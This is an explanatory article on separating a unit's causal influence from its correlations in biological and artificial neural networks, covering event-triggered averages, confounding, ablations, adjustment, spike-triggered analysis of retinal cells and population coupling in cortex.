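# Telling a Unit's Causal Influence from Its Correlations in Trained Neural Networks

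## What a map of co-active units shows, and what it leaves open

A neural network is a collection of simple elements that pass signals to one another. Brains are neural networks, and so are the computer programs that classify images or produce text. A *unit* is an element of either kind whose activity is a single number at each moment. It can be a biological neuron, an artificial neuron, or a channel (a set of artificial neurons that apply the same filter across an image, summarised by one value). Many biological neurons send brief electrical pulses called spikes, and such a unit *fires* when it produces one. Most artificial units have only a level of activity that rises and falls, so researchers choose a threshold and count each crossing as a firing.

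Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between artificial units (the *weights*) until the network performs some task well. Nobody assigns jobs to individual units, so researchers have to work out afterwards what a particular unit does, by recording its activity or by experiment.

Recording is usually the easier way to start. When one unit fires, many others have just been active and others follow, and averaging over many firings shows the typical pattern of activity around that unit's firing. A pattern across many units that recurs around a given unit's firing is a *population motif*. A *correlational map* is any chart built only from recordings that shows which units are active before, with or after a given unit. On such a map, one unit *leads* another if its activity tends to come earlier, and *lags* if it tends to come later.

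A unit that reliably activates before another may be helping to drive it. But both may also depend on a *shared state*, a condition of the input or of the whole network that drives many units at once. For example, a picture of a dog activates hundreds of units in an image classifier, whether or not those units affect each other. The shared state is then a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other.

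### What drives a unit, what accompanies it, what it changes

"What does this unit do?" can mean which inputs and earlier units make it fire, what else is happening in the network when it fires, or what would have been different later if it had stayed silent. A correlational map answers only the second question, though it is easy to mistake for evidence about the other two.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer trained networks, separates descriptions of what makes a component active from descriptions of what happens once it is active. The simplest common method is to collect the inputs on which a component is most active and look for what they have in common. The review classes the result as correlational, even as a description of what makes the component active. One study it cites found that people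 assigned very different meanings to the same direction of internal activity in BERT, a language model, depending on which collection of text the examples came from.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to sort such claims. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If some internal activity predicts refusal, researchers can conclude only that refusal is decodable from that part of the network. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. The claim that the model would have refused a particular prompt had the activity been different is higher on the ladder and needs stronger evidence. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) applies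 the same distinction to models that reason in internal activity instead of written words. A structure that researchers can read out of that activity may not be one that the model uses.

An older experiment shows that a unit's correlations can be a poor guide to its function. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) analysed a simulated chip from early home computers as if it were a brain. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand its design completely. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike while the chip ran Donkey Kong and two other games. A few transistors were strongly "tuned" to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, but the researchers knew from the design that the ones they plotted had no direct relation to it. The tuning probably arose because transistor activity and pixel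 brightness both varied with the stage of the game.

### The event-triggered average

Most of the maps in this field rest on one calculation. Write x_j(t) for the activity of unit j at time step t, and let unit i be the unit whose firings serve as the events. The *event-triggered average* of unit j is

M_j(τ) = E[x_j(t + τ) | unit i fires at t] − E[x_j]

where E means an average and τ is the lag. A negative τ means "before unit i fires" and a positive τ means "after". To compute M_j(−2), one lists every step at which unit i fired, goes two steps back from each, averages unit j's activity at those points, and subtracts unit j's average over the whole recording. Without the subtraction, the busiest units would top every map regardless of what unit i was doing. Repeating the calculation for every unit j and a range of lags gives a grid with a row per unit and a column per lag.

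When the event is a spike, the result is a *spike-triggered average*. The averaged signal can be another unit's activity, a stimulus, or the neuron's own input. With suitably random stimuli, the average can recover the filter through which a sensory neuron responds. *Is the cortical dynamics ergodic?* (2025), a simulation study of spiking networks, averages the neuron's own input. It excludes any spike for which the same neuron fires again between the spike and the lag in question, so that one spike does not affect the average around another.

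*Broadly heterogeneous network topology begets order-based representation by privileged neurons* (2018) averages the activity of a whole simulated population around one neuron's spikes, with the same sign convention. It proposes that, in principle, positive lags measure the neuron's influence on the population and negative lags measure its sensitivity to the population. In practice, many of the simulated neurons spiked only shortly before network-wide bursts, so these averages were informative mostly about sensitivity. The worked example below shows that positive lags can fail to measure influence even with perfect data.

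### Interventions and causal influence

To find out what a unit affects, we first have to define what it means to change the unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention on a variable as setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other causal process alone. In its example, the flame of a gas grill normally depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how the meat cooks depends on the flame. Pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match sets the flame regardless of the gas level. This changes how the meat cooks but not the gas level, because it affects only what depends on the flame. By contrast, observing a low flame while the igniter is pressed is good evidence that the gas is low.

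An *intervention* in a network sets a unit's activity from outside, regardless of the unit's inputs. An *ablation* is an intervention that removes the unit's signal by setting its activity to zero, to its mean, or to its value when the network receives a different input. Simulations also allow less disruptive interventions, as in the 2018 study of privileged neurons, which let the chosen neurons keep spiking and blocked only the spikes' effects on other cells.

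*Causal influence* is the change in a later unit, an output or behaviour that an intervention on a unit produces. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods for artificial networks, write the effect of a unit z on some measure m of the output, for an input x, as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here z₁ is the value the unit takes when the network runs normally, z₂ is the substitute, and "do" marks a value set from outside. The result depends on z₂, so a report of causal influence is incomplete if it omits what replaced the unit's signal. For biological neurons, Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, define one neuron's influence on another as the change in the second neuron's chance of spiking caused by an extra spike in the first. Both definitions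 count indirect routes, so a unit can influence another without a direct connection between them.

### A worked example

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how a map and an experiment can give different results. A shared state S is on at each time step with probability 20%, independently of the other steps. Four units respond to it, directly or indirectly.

- A fires one step after S with probability 0.95 if S was on, and 0.05 if it was off. Nothing connects A to the other units.
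- B1 and B2 each fire two steps after S with probability 0.5, independently of each other, and only if S was on.
- C fires one step after B1 or B2 (or both) fires, and at no other time.

When S is on, at least one of B1 and B2 fires 75% of the time, so C fires in 15% of all steps (0.20 × 0.75). C can fire only if S was on three steps earlier, so when C fires, A fired two steps earlier with probability 0.95. When C fires, B1 fired one step earlier with probability 0.5/0.75, or 0.67.

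| Unit | Lag | Firing rate overall | Firing rate before C fires | Event-triggered average | C's rate with this unit silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| B1 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| B2 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

Silencing B1 cuts C's rate by a third, and silencing B1 and B2 together stops C. Silencing A has no effect on C, yet a reader using the map to look for the source of C's activity would pick A, because it has the highest value and leads B1 and B2.

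When C fires, the probability that S was on rises from 0.2 to 1, an increase of 0.8. S being on raises A's chance of firing by 0.9, and the product, 0.72, is A's entire event-triggered average. For B1 the same product is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The remaining 0.17 of B1's average arises because B1 helps to make C fire, so among steps with S on, B1 is more likely than usual to have fired if C went on to fire. The map adds the two parts, so a unit that closely copies the shared state can outrank one that helps to make C fire.

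Looking at what happens after A fires does not help much. S was on in 83% of the cases where A fires (0.19 out of 0.23), so C fires two steps later 62% of the time, compared with 15% overall. The event-triggered average of C around A's firing is therefore +0.47 at a positive lag. Under the 2018 proposal, this would count as influence, even though A does not influence C.

Timing cannot settle whether one unit influences another either. Granger causality, a common method, tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of a second signal beyond those made from the second signal's own past. A would easily pass this test as a predictor of C if nobody had recorded B1 and B2. *Identification of interacting neural populations*, a review of statistical methods for neural recordings, calls the name "Granger causality" something of a misnomer. It treats the result as predictive, and as evidence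 of causation only where confounding is highly improbable, for instance because a randomised procedure set the values of the first signal.

Ablating one unit at a time can understate what a group does. In the example, silencing either B1 or B2 alone lowers C's rate by 0.05, but silencing both lowers it by 0.15, because on 5% of steps both units fire and either alone would be enough. This is a mild case of *redundancy*, in which several units carry the same signal and removing one changes little. Large language models have much more of it. One way to divide the credit is to compute each unit's *contribution*, the share of an output that a stated rule assigns to it. The rule might average over many ablations or follow gradients (the slopes that measure how an output responds to small changes in a unit). If it averages over both orders of removal, B1 gets 0.05 when removed first and 0.10 when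 removed second, for an average of 0.075. B2 gets the same, and the two contributions add up to C's full rate.

### Adjusting for the shared state

Recordings can sometimes separate real effects from false ones better than the raw map does. If S was recorded, we can compare only the steps when S was on. On those steps, C fires 75% of the time whether or not A fired beforehand, so the false effect of A disappears. The real effect of B1 remains, because C fires 100% of the time after B1 has fired and 50% of the time after it has not. Philosophers say that S *screens off* A from C.

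The general version is the adjustment formula. For a unit X set to the value a,

E[C | do(X = a)] = Σₛ E[C | X = a, S = s] · P(S = s)

The right-hand side contains only quantities from recordings, so it requires no ablation. We average C within each condition of S and weight each average by how common that condition is. With A silent, this gives 0.75 × 0.20 + 0 × 0.80 = 0.15, and with B1 silent, it gives 0.50 × 0.20 + 0 × 0.80 = 0.10. Both match the table's last column.

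*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022), a paper for epidemiologists, sets out three assumptions behind the formula. First, among cases with the same recorded confounder values, nothing except the unit's own effect may link its activity to the outcome. Second, a given activity value must have the same effect whether it arises naturally or is set from outside. Third, every activity value of interest must occur at each combination of confounder values, an assumption called positivity.

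Knowing and recording S is already demanding. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) simulated two unconnected neurons that shared a slowly drifting input. Ordinary regression from one neuron to the other converged on a positive connection strength, and larger samples did not correct the error. An estimate that used random stimulation of the first neuron converged on the true value, zero.

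Stimulation can reintroduce confounding if it excites more than one unit at once. In a three-neuron simulation by Lepperød and colleagues, a pulse of light excited two neurons, but only one of them drove the third. A standard correlation measure nevertheless indicated that both were connected to it. The pulse was an intervention, but because it excited both neurons together, it confounded the measurement as a shared state would.

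### When units do not vary independently

The comparison that ruled out A as a cause of C's firing depended on steps where S is on and A is silent. These make up only 1% of steps, so a recording of 10,000 steps would contain about a hundred. If A followed S with probability 0.999, there would be about two. If A always followed S, there would be none, and we couldn't estimate from the data how often C fires when S is on and A is silent.

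Zivich and colleagues distinguish two reasons a combination can be missing from the data. It may be possible but absent from the sample by chance, in which case more data tends to help. Or it may be impossible in the population under study, in which case the term in the formula is undefined no matter how large the sample is. We can't tell which case applies from the recordings alone. In their illustrative table, all 15 people in one group had taken the action of interest. That is consistent with a population where no one in the group could have gone without taking it, and also with one where 1% of the group had not taken it.

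The worked example contains an impossible combination, B1 firing while S is off. Adjustment gave the right answer for silencing B1 because B1 is silent at least some of the time both when S is on and when it is off, but adjustment cannot give the effect of forcing B1 to fire at every step. An experimenter who did force it would see C fire at every step too.

Suppose now that every unit is an exact function of S. A fires one step after S is on, B1 and B2 fire two steps after, and none of them fires at any other time. C then fires in 20% of steps, and A, B1 and B2 are each 0.80 above their means before it fires. Whenever S has been on, every unit fires at its usual time, so there are no cases of a silent unit to compare with. A second network, in which C depends on A with a two-step delay and has no connection to B1 or B2, would produce identical recordings at every step. Silencing A would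 leave C's rate at 0.20 in the first network but reduce it to zero in the second.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026). Any method that learns from observations alone will, for at least one of the causal models that fit those observations perfectly, have an expected error rate of at least half the largest disagreement between any two of the models about the outcomes of interventions. If the models differ only on configurations that never occur, even unlimited data does not lower this bound. The two wirings above disagree completely about what happens when A is silenced, so no such method can guarantee a more accurate answer to that question than a coin toss.

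Their experiments show the problem in trained networks. They trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits, in which each digit's hue varied with its size. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the classifiers' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases, as often as hue-based labels would have.

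Most artificial networks are deterministic once the input is fixed, so the same picture always produces the same activity in every unit. Real inputs vary in many ways at once, so two units rarely track each other perfectly, and some comparisons are still possible. But adjusting for a coarse description of the input, such as "contains a dog", leaves breed, pose and lighting as possible confounders. Adjusting for the complete input removes every confounder, but it also removes all the variation needed for a comparison. If one has recorded every unit that feeds directly into C, and those units vary separately across inputs, one can see how C depends on each unit while holding the others constant. The more strongly the units correlate, the fewer such comparisons are available, and the more the answer depends on a statistical model to fill the gaps.

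Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that even with unlimited data from every cell in a circuit, sophisticated methods tended to infer connections between neurons that were highly correlated but unconnected. This bias arises when the statistical model differs from the network's true dynamics, a mismatch they regard as inevitable outside a simulation. So recording every unit is not enough to establish what each one affects.

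Causal influence is easier to test in artificial networks than in brains. An artificial network's weights are known exactly, and a computer can set any unit to any value and run the network again. Sharkey and colleagues note that one intervention typically takes one such run, but testing every component of a large model this way can take too much computation to be practical. Gradient-based approximations are faster. Correlational maps remain attractive partly because a single set of recordings yields the averages for every pair of units.

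Ablation results can also be hard to interpret. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors on their chip one at a time. Removing 1,565 of them made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some transistors were needed for only one game, such as Donkey Kong, even though they implement simple functions like addition that aren't specific to that game. Jonas and Kording expected the finding to carry over poorly to other games. The ablations correctly identified what each transistor changed under the conditions tested, but those effects were a poor guide to its function.

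*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) goes further and defends correlational evidence. It aims to predict how a model will respond to unfamiliar inputs, not to interventions. It notes that other sciences routinely rely on correlations, and that even an intervention as precise as editing a single gene can disrupt unrelated processes. This seems right for forecasting. A's activity can help predict that C is about to fire, as long as A keeps following S in the new conditions, but it doesn't show what C will do if someone silences A.

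## Retinal neurons under random light

In the worked example, A had a large event-triggered average because of a shared state that nobody controlled. Experimenters can rule out such confounders by generating the averaged signal at random. Neuroscientists do this with retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. They show the retina a randomly flickering screen and record the cells' spikes. Chichilnisky (2001) described the method in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* and tested it on cells from macaque monkeys and tiger salamanders.

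### Averaging the light before each spike

The screen is a grid of squares. At every time step, each square takes a new brightness from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, independently of the other squares and of earlier steps. This signal is called Gaussian white noise. The analysis uses each square's contrast, which is its brightness minus its mean brightness.

The calculation is again an event-triggered average, this time of the light stimulus. The experimenter counts spikes in short time bins, takes the stretch of stimulus just before each spike, averages these stretches and subtracts the overall average of the stimulus. If a bin contains two spikes, its stretch is counted twice. Each stretch must be longer than the period over which light can affect the cell.

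The resulting spike-triggered average is a short film made up of 11,520 numbers, one for each combination of 256 squares, three colours and 15 time steps. For one macaque cell, the frame 45 milliseconds before a spike showed a bright patch with a faint darker ring around it. The patch is the centre of the cell's receptive field, the area in which light affects its firing. Frames from more than about 200 milliseconds before the spike were grey, so light that early had no correlation with the cell's firing.

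The average from a short recording shows some pattern by chance even if the light has no effect on the cell. *Spike-triggered neural characterization* (Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, 2006), a guide to these methods, recommends shifting the whole sequence of spikes by a random amount relative to the stimulus and recomputing the average. This preserves the spacing between spikes but breaks their link to the light. After 1,000 shifts, one can check whether the real average is larger than chance would produce. The error in the average's shape shrinks with the square root of the number of spikes, so halving the error takes four times as many spikes.

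The random stimulus allows a causal interpretation. Nothing in the retina can influence the numbers that set the brightness, and no outside condition drives both those numbers and the cell. If a bright square tends to come before a spike, light in that square must affect the chance of a spike. Every combination of brightnesses can also occur, so the positivity assumption holds. This reasoning does not apply when the averaged signal is the activity of other neurons, because that activity has not been randomised.

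### The linear-nonlinear-Poisson model

The average shows how the cell weights each part of the stimulus, given one further assumption about how the cell works. The linear-nonlinear-Poisson model describes the cell's response in three stages. In this model, s is the list of contrasts in the recent stimulus, and w, the cell's filter, is a list of weights of the same length.

- The linear stage multiplies each contrast by its weight and adds up the results, giving a single number, w·s.
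- The nonlinear stage converts this number into an expected spike count, N(w·s). The function N can include a threshold below which the cell stays silent, or a ceiling on its firing rate.
- The Poisson stage draws the actual number of spikes at random around that expected count. Earlier spikes make no difference.

Over a long recording, the spike-triggered average approaches

a = E[s · N(w·s)] / E[N(w·s)]

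The spike-triggered average is the average stimulus, with each stimulus weighted by the number of spikes it tends to produce. The mean contrast is zero, so it doesn't need to be subtracted.

Chichilnisky's proof that a has the same shape as w pairs each stimulus with a mirror image. Think of each stimulus as an arrow in a space with one axis per contrast value. Its mirror image, s*, has the same component along w, and the opposite component in every direction at right angles to w. The two arrows are equally long, and Gaussian white noise produces equally long arrows with equal probability. They also have the same value of w·s, so they produce the same expected number of spikes. When we add them, everything except the part along w cancels. Every stimulus has such a partner, so the whole average lies along w:

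a = c · w, where c = E[w·s | spike] / |w|²

Here |w| is the length of w, and the numerator of c is the average filter output just before a spike. The nonlinear function N affects the average only through c, so a threshold or ceiling in N changes the average's size but not its shape. Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, shows that N doesn't have to be continuous.

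To estimate N, one applies the recovered filter to the stimulus at every time bin, groups bins with similar outputs, and averages the spike counts in each group. Chichilnisky fitted the full model to one macaque cell and used it to predict the cell's response to a new random sequence. The typical error was 0.384 spikes per 15-millisecond bin. Averaging the cell's own responses to nine earlier showings of the same sequence gave an error of 0.382, so the model predicted the response almost as well as the repeats did. For a second cell, the model was about as accurate as the average of ten repeats, but averaging more repeats gave a lower error (0.465, against 0.499 for the model). These tests used new flicker of the same kind, so they don't show how well the model predicts responses to very different images.

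### Correlated stimuli

In natural scenes, neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness, so confounding returns. Suppose a cell responds only to the first of two squares, so w = (1, 0), and the squares' contrasts have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. When the first square is bright enough to make the cell fire, the second is usually bright too. The spike-triggered average is therefore proportional to (1, 0.8), even though the second square has no effect on the cell.

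For any correlated Gaussian stimulus, the average is proportional to C·w instead of w. C is the stimulus's covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of contrasts varies together. Since the experimenter knows C or can measure it, the correction is to multiply the average by the inverse matrix:

C⁻¹ · a ∝ w

In the example, this turns (1, 0.8) back into (1, 0). The correction is often called *whitening*, because it removes the effect of correlations that white noise would not have. Schwartz and colleagues point out that it is the same as linear regression of the spikes on the stimulus. Like the adjustment formula, the correction fails if the two squares always match, because C then has no inverse.

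Whitening can also fail even with unlimited data. Paninski proved that if the stimulus still lacks the symmetry of white noise after whitening, the average converges to the wrong filter for at least one response function N. Natural images and sounds typically lack that symmetry. In a simulation by Schwartz and colleagues, a stimulus that lit one element at a time biased the estimated filter towards a single element. Drawing each element's brightness from a uniform distribution biased it in a different direction.

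The size of the error depends on the cell. Chichilnisky notes that many laboratories use squares that are only black or white, which generally lack the required symmetry. The average is still correct if the cell responds linearly, or if its inputs add up light over many frames, because such sums are close to Gaussian. Paninski also proposed another estimator that searches for the filter whose output is most strongly related to the cell's firing. It works for a much wider range of stimuli, but Schwartz and colleagues caution that such searches take more computation and can get stuck on a wrong answer.

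### Cells that respond to a pattern and its negative

The average can also vanish for a highly selective cell. Complex cells in the visual cortex respond about equally to a pattern of light and dark bars and to the same pattern with light and dark swapped. An energy unit, a simple model of such a cell, fires at a rate that depends on (k·s)², where k is its filter and s is the stimulus. Because s and −s produce the same number of spikes, they cancel in the average, and the average filter output before a spike, which sets the size of c, is zero.

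The stimuli before spikes still differ from the rest, because they contain unusually strong versions of the pattern, positive or negative. *Spike-triggered covariance* detects this difference by measuring spread instead of the mean. One subtracts the average from the stimuli that came before spikes and computes their covariance matrix. A standard calculation then finds the patterns, called eigenvectors, along which their spread differs most from that of the whole stimulus.

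Suppose the firing rate is proportional to (k·s)², the filter k has length 1 and the contrasts have variance 1. Just before spikes, the filter's output has a mean of zero but a variance of 3, which makes k stand out clearly because every pattern at right angles to it keeps its variance of 1. A pattern with less variance than usual often indicates suppression, since the cell tends not to fire when that pattern is strong, whether positive or negative.

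*Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) simulated both kinds of unit with 120,000 random stimuli and compared the estimates with the true filters.

| Simulated unit | Method | Correlation with the true filter |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-nonlinear | Spike-triggered average | 0.990 |
| Energy | Spike-triggered average | 0.061 |
| Energy | Spike-triggered covariance | 0.989 |

Someone who computed only the average might conclude that the energy unit did not respond to the stimulus at all.

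Real cells may combine several filters. In *Selectivity for multiple stimulus features in retinal ganglion cells*, Fairhall, Burlingame and colleagues (2006) studied this in salamander cells responding to a uniformly flickering field, where the average gives only one feature. Covariance analysis can find several, but the stimuli must be Gaussian, not merely symmetric. When Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell with two suppressive filters and showed it black-or-white stimuli, the analysis found four filters, two of them spurious. Paninski describes a worse case, in which the recovered filter is at right angles to the true one.

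Even an accurate analysis may not identify the parts of the cell's circuitry. In another simulation by Schwartz and colleagues, a cell summed the outputs of four filters, each tuned to bars at a different angle. The spike-triggered average blended all four and had a round centre and surround, with no preferred angle. Different sets of filters can produce identical responses, so the analysis finds which patterns affect the cell but not which filters the cell physically contains.

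### The effect of earlier spikes

The Poisson stage assumes that earlier spikes don't affect later ones, but a real neuron cannot fire again immediately after a spike. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall (2003), in *What causes a neuron to spike?*, examined the consequences in a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model whose true filter they knew. Its voltage adds up the incoming current and gradually leaks away. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets to zero. Older current counts for less, so the filter is an exponential decay, with a time constant of 10 milliseconds in their simulation.

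The spike-triggered average under white noise did not have this shape. Each reset wipes out the effect of earlier current, so if the neuron last fired 5 milliseconds ago, only the last 5 milliseconds of current can contribute to the next spike. The average therefore mixes many shortened versions of the filter and also includes the current that caused the previous spikes.

Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall tried using only spikes that followed at least 75 milliseconds of silence. The average was still wrong, because selecting for silence excludes currents that would have caused an earlier spike. To recover the exponential filter, they had to add covariance analysis and keep only the patterns confined to the moments just before a spike. The reduced variance of the other patterns reflected the neuron's earlier silence rather than suppression.

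This effect can make a neuron appear to change when it has not. Stronger noise changes the typical gaps between spikes, which changes the mixture of shortened filters and therefore the average. Famulare and Fairhall (2009), in *Feature selection in simple neurons*, found similar shifts in two models with more realistic spikes. The average decayed faster as the noise grew stronger, although the models' parameters stayed fixed. A difference in a cell's average under different lighting is therefore weak evidence that the cell has adapted.

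One solution is to model the effect of earlier spikes directly. In *Prediction and Decoding of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses with a Probabilistic Spiking Model* (2005), Pillow, Paninski and colleagues combined a filter with an integrate-and-fire neuron and added a current after each spike. Their model accurately reproduced the stimulus selectivity and spike timing of primate ganglion cells.

### White noise in artificial image networks

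Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the same approach to image classifiers. They trained a small convolutional network, which slides learned filters across an image, to recognise handwritten digits, and it reached 99.2% accuracy. They then showed it a million white-noise images and averaged the images it assigned to each digit, using the network's answer in place of a spike.

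The averages for 0 to 7 looked recognisably like the digits. Borji and Lin measured how much information the averages carried by matching each real digit to the most similar one. This classified digits correctly 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% by chance and 99.2% for the network itself. For a network trained on small colour photographs in ten classes, the averages did not look like the objects but still gave 23.71% accuracy. The averages therefore captured only a small part of what the classifiers computed.

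How recognisable an average looked was also a poor guide to how informative it was. Borji and Lin also tested logistic regression, a simpler classifier that gives each pixel one weight per digit. Its averages did not resemble digits, yet they classified 47.6% of real digits correctly, compared with 25.8% for the convolutional network's averages.

Borji and Lin also computed averages for individual units inside the networks, which matched the filters the networks had learned. The theory predicts this match in the first layer, because each unit there takes a weighted sum of pixels and applies a fixed function to it. The method is least necessary in that layer, though, since anyone with access to the network can read the weights directly. In the photograph network, they had to replace the usual activation function, which outputs zero for all negative inputs, because some units gave no usable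 filter. They left covariance analysis to future work.

In all these experiments, the researchers randomised the input to the network, not the activity of the unit, so the averages can show what drives a unit but not what it changes downstream. Chichilnisky recorded the macaque cells in retinas kept alive outside the body, and their spike-triggered averages were clear even though their spikes could not reach a brain.

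Borji and Lin ran a separate experiment on downstream effects, in which they raised the activity of units in the digit network and measured its accuracy on noisy digits. Raising the activity associated with a digit in the final layer let the network recognise that digit through heavier noise. Doing the same in the second convolutional layer improved recognition of 3 but worsened recognition of 0 and 1. In the first layer, raising or lowering activity almost always reduced accuracy, even though the filters there were the easiest to recover.

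## Activity across the cortex before one neuron fires

Neuroscientists can also average the activity of the rest of the brain around one neuron's spikes. The calculation is the same as for the flickering screen, but experimenters don't randomise the brain activity they average. Cortical neurons excite and inhibit one another, and sensory input, movement and drowsiness affect large numbers of them at once. These shared influences can confound the average.

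Tsodyks, Kenet and colleagues (1999), in *Linking spontaneous activity of single cortical neurons and the underlying functional architecture*, recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while imaging the surrounding cortex with a dye that responds to the voltage across cell membranes. The pattern of cortical activity was very similar whether the neuron fired spontaneously or in response to the stimulus that drove it best. The neuron's spontaneous firing rate also depended strongly on the pattern at that moment, so the researchers could use the stimulus-evoked patterns to reconstruct its spontaneous activity.

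Chng and Reid (2010) point out that dye imaging blurs together the signals of thousands of neurons. In cat visual cortex, neurons that prefer the same edge orientation sit together in patches, and any neuron in the active patches could have a similar map. A single neuron's firing can therefore be reconstructed from the imaged activity if it reliably fires along with its group, whether or not it affects the group.

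### Maps of the whole cortical surface

Xiao, Vanni and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping cortical mesoscopic networks of single spiking cortical or sub-cortical neurons*, extended the method to most of the upper surface of the mouse cortex. The excitatory cortical neurons of their mice produced a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises, as it does when the neurons fire. A camera filmed a 9-by-9-millimetre area covering both hemispheres while electrodes recorded spikes from single neurons in the cortex or in deeper structures, mainly the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex.

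For each spike, the researchers took the images from three seconds before to three seconds after. They expressed each pixel's brightness as a change from its average over the three seconds before the spike, then averaged these changes across spikes. To make a single map, they kept each pixel's highest value within one second of the spike on either side, so the map doesn't show whether a region was active before or after the neuron fired.

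One neuron in the right barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, fired 1,158 spikes. Its map showed strong activity in the barrel and motor cortices of both hemispheres. Other barrel cortex neurons had similar maps, while maps from deeper neurons varied more.

| Measurement | Cortical neurons | Deeper neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between maps of neighbouring neurons | 93% | 78% |
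| Correlation with the best-matching map from imaging alone | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Neurons with mainly a rise in cortical activity around their spikes | about 80% | about 20% |

To make the imaging-only maps, the researchers picked one pixel and measured how strongly every other pixel's activity correlated with it. They repeated this for every location and chose the map most similar to each neuron's. Choosing the best match from many maps makes the agreement look better. Still, a correlation of 0.85 means that most of a cortical neuron's map was present in the imaging data alone.

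Xiao and colleagues also sorted the time courses of 428 neurons into three types, which they called spike-triggered excitation, spike-triggered inhibition, and inhibition-triggered spiking followed by inhibition. These names imply causes that the recordings can't establish. A fall in cortical activity after a thalamic spike might result from the spike, but it would also appear if the thalamic neuron tended to fire near the end of active periods in the cortex.

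Maps from some deeper neurons included cortical areas that receive no strong direct connections from those neurons' structures, according to an atlas of the mouse brain. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the maps reflect indirect routes through several neurons. A shared state could also produce these maps without any route from the recorded neuron to those areas.

### Why the pattern can be so broad

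A simple model shows how an unconnected neuron can have a map that covers the cortex. Suppose a shared state has strength s(t), and region j follows it with sensitivity b_j, plus noise of its own. The trigger neuron fires more often when s is high but has no connection to any region. Its event-triggered average is

M_j(τ) = b_j · (E[s(t + τ) | the neuron fires at t] − E[s])

The part in brackets is the same for every region, so the map shows the sensitivities b_j, scaled by how much the state differs from its average around a spike. Any other neuron that follows the same state gives the same map, perhaps weaker or stronger. If the state builds up and fades over a second, activity rises across the cortex before the spike and stays high afterwards, even though the spike has no effect.

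Real connections can be hard to see against this background. Suppose 1,000 units each have activity with variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. The trigger neuron sums the activity of 100 of them with equal weights and gets no input from the other 900. If the activity is Gaussian, the spike-triggered average is proportional to C·w, as for correlated stimuli in the retina. This gives 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 for a unit that feeds the neuron and 100 × 0.1 = 10 for one that doesn't.

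The average for the 900 irrelevant units is therefore 92% as high as the average for the real inputs. If the neuron's total input is typically one standard deviation above its mean before a spike, the real inputs average about 0.33 and the irrelevant units about 0.30. With 1,000 independent spikes, the random error in each unit's average is about 0.03, roughly the same as the difference between the two groups.

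Even a rise in a neuron's own input before it fires is weak evidence of how the network is organised. *Is the cortical dynamics ergodic?* simulated spiking networks in which a neuron's average input rose just before a spike, because large upward fluctuations make neurons fire. The input to a single neuron receiving random noise rose in practically the same way. In a randomly wired network, the input returned to its usual level immediately after the spike. When half of the connections were reciprocal, it stayed high for longer because each spike inhibited neurons that would otherwise have inhibited the neuron that fired. We can attribute this longer elevation to the spike because the study controlled the wiring and compared networks that were wired differently.

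### Neurons that follow the population and neurons that don't

The sensitivities in the model suggest a simpler measurement, which is how closely each neuron follows the total activity around it. Okun, Steinmetz and colleagues (2015), in *Diverse coupling of neurons to populations in sensory cortex*, measured this in mice and monkeys. For each neuron, they averaged the summed firing of the other recorded neurons around the times of its spikes. The size of this average at the time of the spike is the neuron's *population coupling*.

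Neighbouring neurons differed widely in how strongly they were coupled. Okun and colleagues called the strongly coupled ones choristers and the weakly coupled ones soloists. To check whether these differences were stable, they compared the two halves of each recording. The rank correlation between halves was 0.76 for 431 neurons in mouse visual cortex and 0.95 for 262 neurons in area V4, a visual area of the monkey cortex.

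The study used a spike-triggered measure because the ordinary correlation between a neuron's spikes and the population's activity depends on the neuron's firing rate. Randomly deleting some of a neuron's spikes lowered that correlation, although the neuron's relation to the population had not changed. The deletions did not affect the spike-triggered measure.

Population coupling also accounted for a substantial part of the correlations between pairs of neurons. In a recording of 100 neurons, 100 coupling values can therefore explain much of the correlation among 4,950 pairs. Many of these pairwise correlations may reflect how strongly the two neurons follow the same population rather than a special link between them.

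Okun and colleagues then tested whether population coupling had a causal basis. When they used light to raise the activity of the local population, a neuron's coupling predicted its response. In separate experiments, they measured coupling in living mice, then tested for connections between the same neurons in slices of brain tissue. Strongly coupled neurons tended to receive more connections from their neighbours.

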